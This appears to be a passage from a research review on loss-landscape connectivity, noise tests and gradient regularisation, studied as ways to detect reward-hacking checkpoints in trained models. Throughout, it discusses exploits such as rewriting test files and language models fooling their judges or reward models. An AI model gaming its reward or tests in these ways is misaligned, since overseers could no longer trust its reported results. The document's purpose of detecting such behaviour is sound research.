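Each altered test set changes one ingredient and leaves the rest alone. If D is the original test set, and D(a) is the same set with one ingredient changed to the value a, then a network with weights θ is *invariant* to that ingredient when

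L(θ; D) = the average over a of L(θ; D(a)).

In words, changing the ingredient does not raise the loss. Lubana and colleagues call two networks *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to exactly the same ingredients. Despite its name, the definition concerns the networks' behaviour, not their inner workings. It is also all-or-nothing, so a network that relies on the box a little can count as similar to one that relies on it heavily, because neither is invariant to it. By the same standard, a checkpoint with a hack rate of 10 per cent would count as similar to one with a rate of 50 per cent.

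### A curve but no straight line

On pictures with the box, the straight line between the cue model and the clean model had a barrier. The order of the units could have caused it, so the researchers reordered one network's units with a method from Ainsworth and colleagues. The method runs the same pictures through both networks, records how strongly each unit responds, and pairs the units in each layer so that partners respond as similarly as possible. The barrier remained, and matching on pictures with the box instead of the originals made no noticeable difference.

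Lubana and colleagues easily found curved paths using the quadratic curve and search method of Garipov and colleagues. The search adjusts the bend weights θ_M to lower the loss at randomly drawn points t on the curve. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of training pictures with respect to the weights of the model at t, then multiplies it by 2t(1−t), the share of θ_M in that model, to get the gradient for θ_M. This factor is 0.5 in the middle of the curve but only 0.095 at t = 0.05, so the search has little control over the curve near its ends.

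The path depends on the training data because only the pictures in these batches constrain it. When those pictures contain the box, the box and the picture both predict the label. A model halfway along the path can then use either one, or some mixture, at the same loss, and the search does not favor any of these. Lubana and colleagues ran the search on pictures with the box and again on pictures without it. The curves that kept accuracy high on pictures with the box did not keep it high on the altered test sets.

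The mechanism changed along every path, straight or curved. This follows almost from the definitions, because the model at one end fails when the box is removed and the model at the other end does not. The response to the box must therefore change somewhere along any continuous path between them. The experiment also showed that this change can happen along a curve with a single bend without any loss of accuracy on the training task.

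A theorem by Berfin Simsek and colleagues gives reason to expect such a curve between large networks, even when the two networks use different mechanisms. If every layer has at least one unit more than the minimum needed to fit the data perfectly, and the activation function is smooth and of a certain kind, then all perfect solutions belong to one connected set. The proof does not depend on what the data look like, so Lubana and colleagues could apply it directly to models with different mechanisms. A reward averaged over a language model's sampled outputs is not the loss in the theorem, but language models have so many spare units that one should expect something similar.

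### From a missing line to a different mechanism

Straight paths are rarer. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks have no low-loss straight path between them, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of the units, then the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. The conjecture still allows some mechanistically dissimilar networks to have a flat line between them, as the code models did.

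To test this, the researchers trained cue models for another 100 passes over pictures without the box. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each training step), the loss on pictures with the box stayed flat along the line from the old weights to the new ones, and the network kept using the box. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared and the network stopped using the box. A barrier also appeared at small learning rates if the box had matched the label in every original training picture. That network had learned nothing about planes or cats that it could reuse, so it needed a new mechanism to fit the new pictures.

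In a similar experiment with little clean data, the researchers trained networks with the box on 60 per cent of the pictures, then fine-tuned them at a small learning rate on 2,500 pictures without it. The fine-tuned networks classified 75.8 per cent of pictures correctly when there was no box. But when the box and the picture indicated different classes, they chose the box's class about nine times in ten. If exploits behave like this, fine-tuning an exploiting checkpoint on tasks without the loophole could raise its honest score and leave the exploit intact, and a flat line between the two checkpoints would be a warning sign of this.

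Lubana and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting with one hidden layer, that no flat line can join two networks that use features of different complexity, even after their units are reordered. For example, a single threshold might detect one feature, while the other needs several. A flat line requires matching units to switch on for the same inputs, but features of different complexity make the units switch on at different rates. The conjecture that matters here is the converse, that networks with no such line between them use different mechanisms, and for this the paper has evidence but no general proof. In a small experiment with 512 hidden units, networks that used the same feature could be joined by a straight line, in one case only after reordering, and networks that used features of different complexity could not.

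The theorem also has a gap that matters for exploits, since the loss could in principle stay flat along the line between two models that use different features of the same complexity. Lubana and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because ordinary training would pick up both features at once. Reinforcement learning could be different, because the model may try one way of earning the reward early and never find the other.

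### Fine-tuning towards a barrier

If a barrier goes with a change of mechanism, one could try to change the mechanism by creating a barrier. This is the idea of *connectivity-based fine-tuning*, which Lubana and colleagues built to remove a shortcut using only a small set of clean pictures. It starts from the cue model θ_C and trains new weights θ on the sum of three terms:

- the ordinary classification loss on clean pictures;
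- a barrier term |1 − L(θ(t))|, where θ(t) is a random point on the straight line from θ to θ_C and L is its loss on pictures with the box;
- an invariance term, which penalises differences between the network's average internal response to each class with the box and without it.

The barrier term pushes the loss between the old and new weights up to 1, at which point the models there give the correct class a typical probability of about 37 per cent. Without this ceiling, training could go on raising the loss for ever. The points are drawn mostly from around the middle of the line. Here are the accuracies, in per cent, of ResNet-18 networks that first trained on CIFAR-10 with the box on 60 per cent of the pictures and then on 2,500 clean ones:

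| Method | Box removed | Box in place | Box moved at random | Picture swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The results in the last row are close to those of an ideal network that uses only the picture, and accuracy on clean pictures falls by less than two points. Training from scratch on the same 2,500 pictures gave only 47.5 per cent, so the method keeps most of what the network learned from the pictures with boxes.

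The treatment worked less well on CIFAR-100. When 90 per cent of the training pictures had the cue, the treated network scored 72.9 per cent with the cue and 28.5 per cent without it, so it still relied heavily on the shortcut.

The researchers also removed one term at a time. On CIFAR-10 the barrier term contributed little. Without it, accuracy with the box moved at random was still 69.3 per cent, although the network followed the box more often when someone swapped the picture (24.4 per cent). On CIFAR-100 the barrier term was essential, and removing it reduced accuracy with a random cue from 36.4 to 17.5 per cent.

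On Dominoes, a network trained without the invariance term, with the cue on 80 per cent of the pictures, scored 71.3 per cent with no clothing in view and 20.1 per cent with the matching clothing. Lubana and colleagues suggest that it had learned to rule out the class the cue indicated. If so, random clothing should have done little harm, but accuracy with it was only 22.2 per cent. It seems more likely that any clothing now disrupted the network's predictions. Even networks trained from scratch on clean pictures dropped from 48.5 to 31 per cent when clothing appeared. Whichever explanation is right, training had produced a barrier without producing the intended behaviour, so a barrier between an exploiting checkpoint and a second one does not prove that the second is honest.

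### Text classifiers from one pretrained model

The cue and clean models were trained on different data, and neither started from a pretrained network, both of which make a barrier more likely. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied models that shared their training data and nearly all of their starting weights. No one planted a shortcut, and the models developed different ways of generalizing by chance.

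The largest set of models came from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The runs differed only in the order of the data and in the random starting values of a small classification layer on top. On average, pairs of these models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of ordinary MNLI examples.

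A model can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences share their words. Given "The dog scared the cat", such a model correctly accepts "The cat was scared by the dog", but it also accepts "The dog was scared by the cat". McCoy and others built the diagnostic set HANS from pairs on which such shortcuts fail. Juneja and colleagues mainly used HANS pairs that share words but whose second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that only compares words gets nearly all of them wrong.

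The paper adds two more tasks. In QQP, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The diagnostic set, PAWS, contains questions with rearranged words. In CoLA, a model decides whether a sentence is acceptable English ("Betsy buttered the toast" is, "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not). The diagnostic sentences come from a separate group of linguistics papers.

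To sort the models, the researchers interpolated between every pair in steps of a tenth and measured the loss on ordinary examples of the task. They replaced the usual barrier with the *convexity gap*, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50. No point is higher than the ends, so the usual barrier is zero. But the third point is 0.10 higher than the second and fourth, so the convexity gap is 0.10. A clustering algorithm then grouped the models so that gaps within a group were small.

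On each task the algorithm found one large cluster and one small one, with these average scores:

| Task | Models | Score on ordinary examples (large; small cluster) | Score on the diagnostic set (large; small cluster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 100 | 84.4%; 83.9% | 30.1%; 9.6% |
| QQP | 100 | 0.879; 0.872 | 0.436; 0.424 |
| CoLA | 48 | 0.601; 0.600 | 0.537; 0.576 |

The QQP scores are F1 scores and the CoLA scores are correlations, and 1 is perfect for both. The small MNLI cluster has 12 models, all of which do badly on HANS. Models within a cluster are linearly connected, and lines between clusters cross a barrier. On CoLA the small cluster is a single model that did better on the diagnostic set than the average of the other 47, so a barrier can separate a better model from the rest as well as a worse one.

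These results show that starting from the same pretrained model does not guarantee that loss stays flat along the line between two fine-tuned models. The clusters also tended to stay separate. When Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP models through training, some near the border of the small cluster drifted towards the large one, but those near the small cluster's centre moved closer to it.

Sharpness predicted a model's HANS score poorly, while the model's position relative to the two clusters predicted it much better. This is only indirect evidence about noise tests, because the researchers measured sharpness as the worst loss within a tiny box around the weights, not the average loss under random noise. It does suggest that a model that uses a shortcut need not sit in a narrower minimum than one that does not. The researchers also easily found curved paths between the clusters. The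 loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant along these paths, but the loss on HANS rose to a peak partway along. Models in the middle of a curve can therefore rely on a shortcut more heavily than the model at either end, and the hack rate may likewise peak between an exploiting checkpoint and an honest one.

### How much the clusters explain

The models in the large MNLI cluster also use shortcuts, so they should not be considered honest. They average 30 per cent on these HANS pairs, where random guessing would get 50. They are also more likely than models in the other cluster to accept any second sentence that forms a grammatical part of the first. The barrier therefore separates models with different shortcuts, which Juneja and colleagues conclude are based on syntax in one cluster and on unordered words in the other.

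Juneja and colleagues report that cluster membership explains only some of the low HANS scores, although *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the split by HANS score and the split by connectivity as essentially the same. On QQP, the clusters' mean ordinary scores are seven standard deviations apart, while their mean PAWS scores are 2.4 apart. The barrier may therefore partly separate better-trained models from worse-trained ones. Plain distance between the weights sorted the models about as well as the convexity gap did, as expected if barriers grow with the square of the distance.

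The MNLI and QQP runs started from the same weights except for the classification layer, which was initialized randomly in each run. When the researchers trained that layer alone before training the whole network, the barriers shrank and the clusters nearly disappeared. Training the last layer alone has a single basin, so all the runs began the second stage from about the same weights. The CoLA runs started with identical layers and differed only in the order of the data, yet a barrier still separated one model in 48 from the others. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, did better on HANS and showed no clear clusters, although some of its barriers were about as high as BERT's.

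These details suggest lower barriers between two policies trained from the same language model. Reinforcement learning normally reuses the model's existing output layer, so there is no randomly initialized layer to make the runs diverge, and current models have had far more pretraining than BERT. The CoLA outlier shows that a barrier is still possible.

### Identical answers and large barriers

Models that share a mechanism often have loss barriers between them in raw weights, so the lack of a straight low-loss path between two models is not safe evidence that their mechanisms differ. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from different random starts to classify elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is 0 if it has finitely many solutions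 in fractions. The networks have to tell curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1 using 128 numbers derived from counts of the equation's solutions in modular arithmetic. The Mestre–Nagao sum is a known formula that estimates the rank from such numbers.

Konda interpolated between all 1,225 pairs at 21 points per line and defined the barrier as one minus the lowest accuracy on the line. The barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.556. Accuracy at the worst point of an average line was therefore about 44 per cent, compared with 99 per cent at the ends and about 50 per cent for guessing. At the highest barrier, the interpolated network was right only 11 per cent of the time, so reversing its answers would have made it right 89 per cent of the time. It could still tell the curves apart but gave them the wrong labels, which looks like a mismatch between the parts of the two networks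 rather than a loss of what they had learned.

The 50 networks gave the same answer on 99.2 per cent of test curves on average. This is weaker evidence of a shared method than it seems, because two networks with 99.1 per cent accuracy and independent errors would agree about 98.2 per cent of the time. The BERT models also show that networks can agree on ordinary examples while using different methods. The networks' internals provide better evidence. All 50 rely mainly on the inputs at prime positions, which determine all the others, and Konda found the same broad structure in each. In the one network studied in detail, the input weights of the most informative unit closely follow the weights in the Mestre–Nagao formula, with a correlation of 0.952.

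These results show that a barrier between transformers with different random starts, measured without first aligning the networks, can't be used to tell whether they use the same mechanism. The results don't refute the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues, because Konda did not align the networks before interpolating and attributes the barriers to symmetries.

Reordering the units is not enough for transformers. A transformer's attention heads determine which parts of the input to combine, and each head does so only through the product of two weight matrices, called query and key. If each matrix were a single number, a head with query 2 and key 3 would have the product 6, and so would a head with query 6 and key 1. These heads behave identically, but averaging their weights gives query 4 and key 2, with the product 8. If one head has 2 and 3 and the other has −2 and −3, both averages are zero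 and the averaged head stops working. Real heads use larger matrices, and each head has infinitely many equivalent versions.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) account for these symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They compare heads by their products, match the order of heads and units, and rotate the internal space in which a transformer's layers exchange information. They found straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained image transformers and between GPT-2 language models, where reordering alone often leaves a barrier. Symmetries other than the order of units therefore matter for transformers, although Lubana and colleagues had expected them to matter little for networks found by ordinary training. Their expectation may still hold for the image networks they studied.

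Even a thorough alignment can fail. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that matching the weights of a network with more than two layers is NP-hard, and no efficient exact method is known for such problems. When Kiss and colleagues aligned pairs of ResNet-20 networks trained on the same pictures, large barriers remained at standard and double width. There is no obvious reason why narrow networks should differ in mechanism more than wide ones do. A barrier that remains after alignment is therefore evidence that two models use different mechanisms only if the same procedure removes the barrier between two models known to share a mechanism.

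### Barriers that come from the optimiser

The training algorithm can also affect the path between two models. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two algorithms for updating weights, the widely used AdamW and the newer Muon. Each favours certain solutions among the many that fit the data. AdamW limits the size of the largest single weight, while Muon limits how much a weight matrix can stretch any input.

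For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the solutions allowed by one optimiser's limit form a connected set if the layer is wide enough. Two optimisers' sets may not overlap, but in a wide network a path of perfect solutions still joins them. In a narrow network, there may be no such path. They constructed a dataset for which AdamW and Muon, training a network with just two hidden units, end in separate pieces of the set of perfect solutions. Every path between these pieces, straight or curved, reaches a squared-error loss of at least ½. The choice of optimiser alone can therefore put a loss barrier between two models trained on the same data.

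The effect looks milder in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on five text collections and aligned them with a method based on that of Theus and colleagues. Barriers of 0.26 to 0.45 remained on straight lines between models trained with AdamW. At a barrier of 0.4, the model gives each correct token about a third less probability than a blend of the two end models would. Letting the path bend once, at a trainable point, cut the barriers to between 0.04 and 0.06. Such a path also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model. In the paper's example, the loss was 3.51 at one end, 3.48 at the other and no more than 3.55 at the points in between. Along the path, the internal structure of the weight matrices changed steadily from one optimiser's pattern to the other's.

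These results give a second reason to be careful with the conjecture. Two GPT-2 models trained on the same data with the same optimiser can have a barrier of 0.4 on the best straight line a good method finds. Either the models differ in mechanism even though no one planted a difference, or the alignment is incomplete, and we cannot tell which from the barrier's height. An optimiser's settings may also matter. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) notes that high learning rates and small batches are known to favour flat minima. An exploiting and an honest checkpoint should therefore come from the same optimiser with the same settings. Otherwise, a barrier between them might reflect differences in the optimiser or its settings.

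### How a shortcut differs from an exploit

Shortcuts and exploits both produce good scores without requiring the ability that the scores are meant to measure. A model can have that ability and still use either one, like the network that recognised three-quarters of the clean pictures but relied on the box whenever it was present.

Shortcuts and exploits differ in how they can be detected. A network that uses the box gives the right answer on every picture with a correct box, so an experimenter needs altered pictures to detect the shortcut. An exploit is usually visible in the output itself, for example as a rewritten test file, so an experimenter can often measure the hack rate along a path directly. Some exploits are as hard to see in the output as shortcuts. For example, a function that recognises only the leap years 2000 and 2024 passes its tests, and someone who did not read the code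 would have to try another leap year to find the fault.

Classifiers also differ from policies in how the two ends of the path compare. On a picture with the box, the cue model and the clean model give the same label, but the averaged network between them fails. An exploiting policy and an honest one earn the reward with different outputs, so the relevant test of a model between them is whether it still completes either output.

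Classifiers differ from policies trained by reinforcement learning mainly in how they learn. A classifier trains on labels, so every picture with a box pushes its weights towards using the box, whatever the network did before. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model has already produced. If an exploit turns up once in 100,000 attempts and each training step uses 1,000 attempts, the model will first be rewarded for it after about 100 steps on average. The starting model must already produce an exploit occasionally for it to be learned this way, so a small change to the weights may be enough to make it common. Labels can move a network much further from where it began. The barriers between classifiers trained from scratch are therefore probably higher than those between two policies trained by reinforcement learning from the same language model.

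## Simulated robots: policies from the same training run and from different runs

Reinforcement learning usually trains simulated robots from random weights rather than a pretrained model, so two runs may share little except the task. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, applied both noise and interpolation to such policies. They worked mainly with four robots in the physics simulator Brax: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged ant. They did not look for exploits, but their results show how ordinary policies respond to the two tests, which is the baseline for judging an exploiting one.

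### The return after one more update

A robot acts for up to 1,000 steps and receives a reward at each step. Its *return* is the sum of these rewards. The *return landscape* is the function R(θ) that maps a policy's weights θ to its return from one fixed starting position. The simulator and the policies are deterministic, so the same weights always give the same return.

Training changes the weights in small updates, each based on a random batch of experience. A different batch would have given slightly different weights and perhaps a different return. Rahn and colleagues define the *post-update return* of a policy with weights θ as R(u(θ, X)), where u is the algorithm's update rule and X is the random batch. Its distribution shows how the return varies near θ, much as a noise test does, but in the directions that training would take.

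The mean of this distribution can hide a serious weakness. Suppose policy A returns 3,000 after every possible update, while policy B returns 3,300 after 90 per cent of updates and 300 after the rest. Both have a mean of 3,000. To tell such policies apart, the researchers use the *left-tail probability*,

LTP = P[0 ≤ Y < ½ · mode(Y)],

where Y is the post-update return and the mode is its most common value. Here the LTP is 0 for policy A and 10 per cent for policy B.

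The study measured 600 policies per robot, taking ten checkpoints from each of 20 runs for each of three common algorithms, TD3, SAC and PPO. It made 1,000 separate updates from each checkpoint and ran every resulting policy. Policies with the same mean return differed greatly in how much their returns varied across updates. For many policies, a single update sometimes cut the return by more than half, and in the worst cases this happened after roughly 10 per cent of updates.

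Two hopper policies with similar returns show a possible cause of such a difference. One moves with a curved gait that is sometimes faster but often fails after an update. The other hops upright, which can be slower but is very stable. An exploit that depends on similarly delicate movements would probably do badly in a noise test. But the curved gait is a risky way of doing the task, not an exploit, so fragility alone does not identify an exploit.

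### Sudden missteps

To see how the failures happen, Rahn and colleagues picked ten fragile TD3 policies for each robot. For each policy, they compared an updated copy that still did well with one whose return had fallen below half the mode. The two copies usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The walker fell over, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah, whose episodes do not end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

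A low return after a small change to the weights therefore does not necessarily mean that the policy has lost its skill. The effect of a change also depends on the length of the task. If a change gives a robot a one in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, the robot will fall in about 10 per cent of 1,000-step episodes but in only 0.1 per cent of ten-step ones. An exploit that takes many steps may look fragile for this reason alone, so it should be compared with an honest skill that takes about as many steps.

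Networks that behave much alike can also differ in fragility. The researchers trained new networks to copy the actions of TD3 policies, and the copies performed about as well as the originals. The correlation between the LTPs of copies and originals was 0.98 on HalfCheetah but only 0.22 on the walker. However, the updates also differed, because those for the copies came from the copying task.

A little more training can make a fragile policy more stable. Rahn and colleagues continued training some policies but rejected any update that clearly lowered the mean of the worst post-update returns. After 40 gradient steps, this had reduced the LTP more than ordinary training had. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, changed PPO to penalise situations in which it predicts unusually extreme returns. This cut the standard deviation of the walker's post-update returns from 799 to 196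 at a similar level of performance, but raised HalfCheetah's from 265 to 413. The same exploit might likewise be fragile in one checkpoint and robust in another, so a noise test should include several exploiting checkpoints.

### Lines within a run and between runs

Rahn and colleagues used TD3 policies for their interpolation study. They first plotted the return along the line in weight space between policies with similar mean returns but different stability. When both policies came from the same run, the return went from erratic to smooth without passing through a region of low return, even though at least 100,000 training steps separated them. When the policies came from different runs, the return was very low over long stretches of the line.

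They then counted how often the return collapsed along the line between two policies. For each robot they sampled 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 pairs from different runs, and evaluated 100 policies along each line. To estimate the mean return after a small update, they added Gaussian noise to these policies with a standard deviation of 3×10⁻⁴, which was also the learning rate and is roughly how far one step of the optimiser moves a weight. A point counted as a collapse if its return was below 10 per cent of the lower of the two endpoint returns. There were almost no collapses between policies from the same run, but many between policies from different runs. A smaller experiment with PPO on four Atari games showed the same difference.

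The 10 per cent threshold misses many barriers. If the two ends earn 3,000 and 2,000, a fall to 250 at the midpoint does not count as a collapse, although it is 2,250 below the average of the two. For twelve same-run pairs, the researchers plotted the mean return under noise. It stayed about constant or changed smoothly along each line, which is better evidence against smaller barriers. The threshold would be even less suitable for exploits, because an exploit may earn far more proxy reward than honest behaviour, and the return could then fall very far without dropping below a tenth of the honest return.

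Suppose a robot learns to run and later, in the same training run, discovers a fault in the simulator that earns it more reward. The same-run results suggest that the proxy reward would not collapse on the line between the earlier, honest checkpoint and the later, exploiting one. This prediction is tentative because Rahn and colleagues did not select pairs in which the robot had switched to a different strategy. A collapse would be strong evidence of isolation, since ordinary pairs from one run almost never show one.

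If the honest and exploiting checkpoints came from separate runs, a collapse between them would be weak evidence about exploitation, because collapses are also common between ordinary policies from separate runs. Differences in the order of the hidden units may partly cause these collapses, since the researchers interpolated the raw weights without first matching units. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) matches them before averaging separately trained robot policies.

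A third option is to start separate runs from one trained model and give them different rewards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tested this on several tasks, including simulated locomotion. They consistently found no barrier in any of the rewards, but warn that this fails for models trained from scratch. Training one copy of a robot policy with a loose reward and another with a strict reward would fit this design.

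### Two routes across a grid

Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run may specialise in one kind of behaviour, but they leave open whether barriers of low return separate behaviours that differ greatly. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of such a barrier, at least on a straight line. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 5×5 grid. Going right leads to a reward in one corner, and going down leads to a larger reward in another. About a quarter of the random starting weights led to a policy that reached only the smaller reward, even though the researchers calculated the gradients exactly. On the line between a policy that goes right and one that goes down, the return fell into a sharp valley.

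The order of the units cannot explain this valley, because the policy has no hidden units, only one weight for each action in each cell. Suppose the first policy prefers right in every cell as strongly as the second prefers down. The policy halfway between them then goes right or down with equal probability. It reaches the top right corner only if it chooses right four times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 16, and it reaches the bottom left corner with the same probability. In the other 14 cases out of 16, it changes direction on the way and misses both rewards. Models between an honest and an exploiting checkpoint could fail in the same way, by starting one strategy and continuing with the other.

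Making the policies act more randomly removed the valley from this line. For the hopper and the walker, it also made reward rise steadily along some lines from a poor policy to a good one, but Ahmed and colleagues found no such lines for HalfCheetah. Whether a barrier appears can therefore depend on how randomly the policies act, so a tester should keep the amount of randomness the same in every comparison.

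Ahmed and colleagues also warn, citing Draxler and colleagues, that optima which look isolated on a straight line may still be joined by another route. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such routes exist for a whole class of reinforcement-learning problems. If there are finitely many states and every policy keeps returning to all of them, the policies that earn at least a given return always form one connected set. To join two policies π₁ and π₂, the proof gives action a in state s the probability

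π_α(a|s) = [α μ₁(s) π₁(a|s) + (1−α) μ₂(s) π₂(a|s)] / [α μ₁(s) + (1−α) μ₂(s)],

where μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) are the shares of time that the two policies spend in s, and α runs from 0 to 1.

In each state, this mixture mostly follows whichever policy visits that state more often. On the grid, the agent would choose between right and down at the start and then stick to its choice. For any reward function, the average reward at each point on the path is exactly the weighted average of the two end values. So in these problems, a single path joins an honest policy to an exploiting one without a barrier in either the proxy reward or the true reward.

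Zeng and colleagues extend the result only to neural networks whose first layer has at least twice as many units as there are states. The theorem therefore doesn't cover robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, or, in practice, language models, which have far too many possible inputs. It also assumes that the policy receives the full state as input.

Researchers can also deliberately train policies with different behaviours to be connected in weight space. *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts PPO and a related algorithm to train a continuous range of such policies, which react differently when the environment changes.

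### The width of a neighbourhood

The training algorithm also affects how much noise a policy can tolerate. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with two methods that search by randomly changing the weights. Evolution strategies keep one network and move it towards the perturbed copies with the highest rewards. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of networks, mutates them and retains the best. They trained policies on sequences of changing tasks and measured each policy's neighbourhood in weight space at the end of tasks it had solved.

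They define the *neighbourhood width* as the amount of noise at which half of the perturbed policies no longer solve the task. A policy solves a task if it achieves at least half of the best method's improvement over an untrained network. For most tasks, they scale the noise to the length of each weight matrix. This matters because in many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged but changes the effect of a fixed amount of noise.

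In thirteen settings with small control problems and grid rooms, the median width was 3.9 times PPO's for evolution strategies and 2.3 times PPO's for the genetic algorithm. For evolution strategies, the ratio ranged from 2.7 on MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb a hill, to 34 on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. All these policies solved their tasks, so the training method alone can make a large difference to the result of a noise test.

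The differences were much smaller for larger networks. On HalfCheetah, where the researchers measured changes in the robot's actions instead of its return, the neighbourhoods around policies from evolution strategies were only 1.05 to 1.8 times as wide as those around policies from PPO. On Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles that needs a policy with more than a million weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 spoiled 6 per cent of the perturbed policies from evolution strategies and 7 per cent of those from PPO.

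PPO earned higher returns than evolution strategies on HalfCheetah. Nisioti and colleagues suggest this is because good solutions there are finely tuned, and gradient steps can climb narrow peaks that evolution strategies smooth over. If an exploit is a narrow peak, gradient training could find it where evolution strategies would miss it.

Random noise might understate PPO's tolerance, because PPO moves along gradients and its policies could tolerate larger changes in those directions. It might also overstate it, because *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) found that in many common environments the return often drops suddenly along the gradient direction. When Nisioti and colleagues moved PPO's policies along the path that its weights took during the next task, the policies typically lost the ability to do the old task at the same distance as in random directions.

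The genetic algorithm also provides an exception to the pattern that policies from one run average well. In half of the runs on MountainCar without task changes, the network with the population's average weights never reached the goal, although the best network did. Nisioti and colleagues think the networks drifted apart because many earned equal returns, so selection could not keep them together. A policy that keeps training long after finding an exploit could drift similarly. Any report of a barrier between honest and exploiting checkpoints should therefore include the distance between them, even when both come from one run.

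## Sharpness while a language model learns to fool its judge

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that when a language model exploits its proxy reward, its weights often sit on a narrow peak of that reward. If they are right, an exploiting checkpoint should lose reward quickly when its weights are perturbed, and a training method that avoids sharp peaks should also avoid many exploits. They tested the idea on models of up to 3 billion weights, with proxy rewards from trained reward models, fixed rules and a judge model.

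Developers train a *reward model* on pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with a label for the answer people preferred. The model gives each answer a score R, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = s(R(a₁) − R(a₂)), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 per cent. The *Bradley–Terry loss* is the average of −log P over the preferences people expressed. It is high when the reward model scores the rejected answer well above the preferred one.

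A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, which usually come from the policy before reinforcement learning. The standard defence against exploits is therefore a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This also limits how much the policy can learn. Ackermann and colleagues replace it with *gradient regularisation*, in which training maximises

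J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖².

Here J(θ) is the expected proxy reward, ∇J(θ) is its gradient (its slope with respect to each weight), and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty increases with the steepness of the reward at the policy's current weights, regardless of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

### From a flat peak to an accurate reward

The argument starts with the link between small gradients and flat peaks. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂,

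|J(θ₁) − J(θ₂)| ≤ ‖∇J(ζ)‖ · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

for some point ζ on the line between them, so the reward changes little across a region where gradients are small. At the exact top of any smooth peak the gradient is zero, however sharp the peak is. The penalty can still tell sharp peaks from flat ones because training on random batches keeps the policy moving around near the top. At a given distance from the top, a peak with ten times the curvature has ten times the gradient and a hundred times the penalty.

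Ackermann and colleagues call a maximum θ* flat, with radius ρ and tolerance τ, if

J(θ*) − J(θ* + v) ≤ τ for every weight change v of length at most ρ.

In words, no change to the weights within that radius costs more than τ in expected reward.

The next step goes from weights to outputs. It assumes that outputs are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints, and that the policy is Gaussian: each output is a mean that depends on the weights, plus random noise Z of fixed spread. Changing the weights then shifts the mean output. If small weight changes cost little reward, so do the small shifts in output that they cause. Call two outputs a *sharp pair* if they lie within a distance δ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than K. The probability of drawing such a pair from the policy is at most

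2·P(‖Z‖ > r), with r = (K/δ − G)/b and G = τ/D + bD/2 + b·E‖Z‖,

provided that K/δ is greater than G. Here b limits how quickly the proxy's slope can change between outputs, and D is the distance that the mean output can move while the loss of reward stays within τ. A smaller τ makes G smaller and r larger, so sharp pairs become rarer.

Finally, the argument assumes that the true reward is smooth, meaning that the true rewards of two outputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Two nearly identical outputs are then about equally good, and a proxy that scores them very differently must be wrong. If K is greater than Lδ, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

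2·[s(K) − s(Lδ)]² · P(sharp pair).

Suppose the true rewards of nearby outputs differ by at most 0.5, so that either output in a pair is preferred at most 62 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the proxy scores of a sharp pair differ by more than 2, so that the proxy predicts one output will be preferred at least 88 per cent of the time. If one pair in ten is sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.013. For comparison, a reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69.

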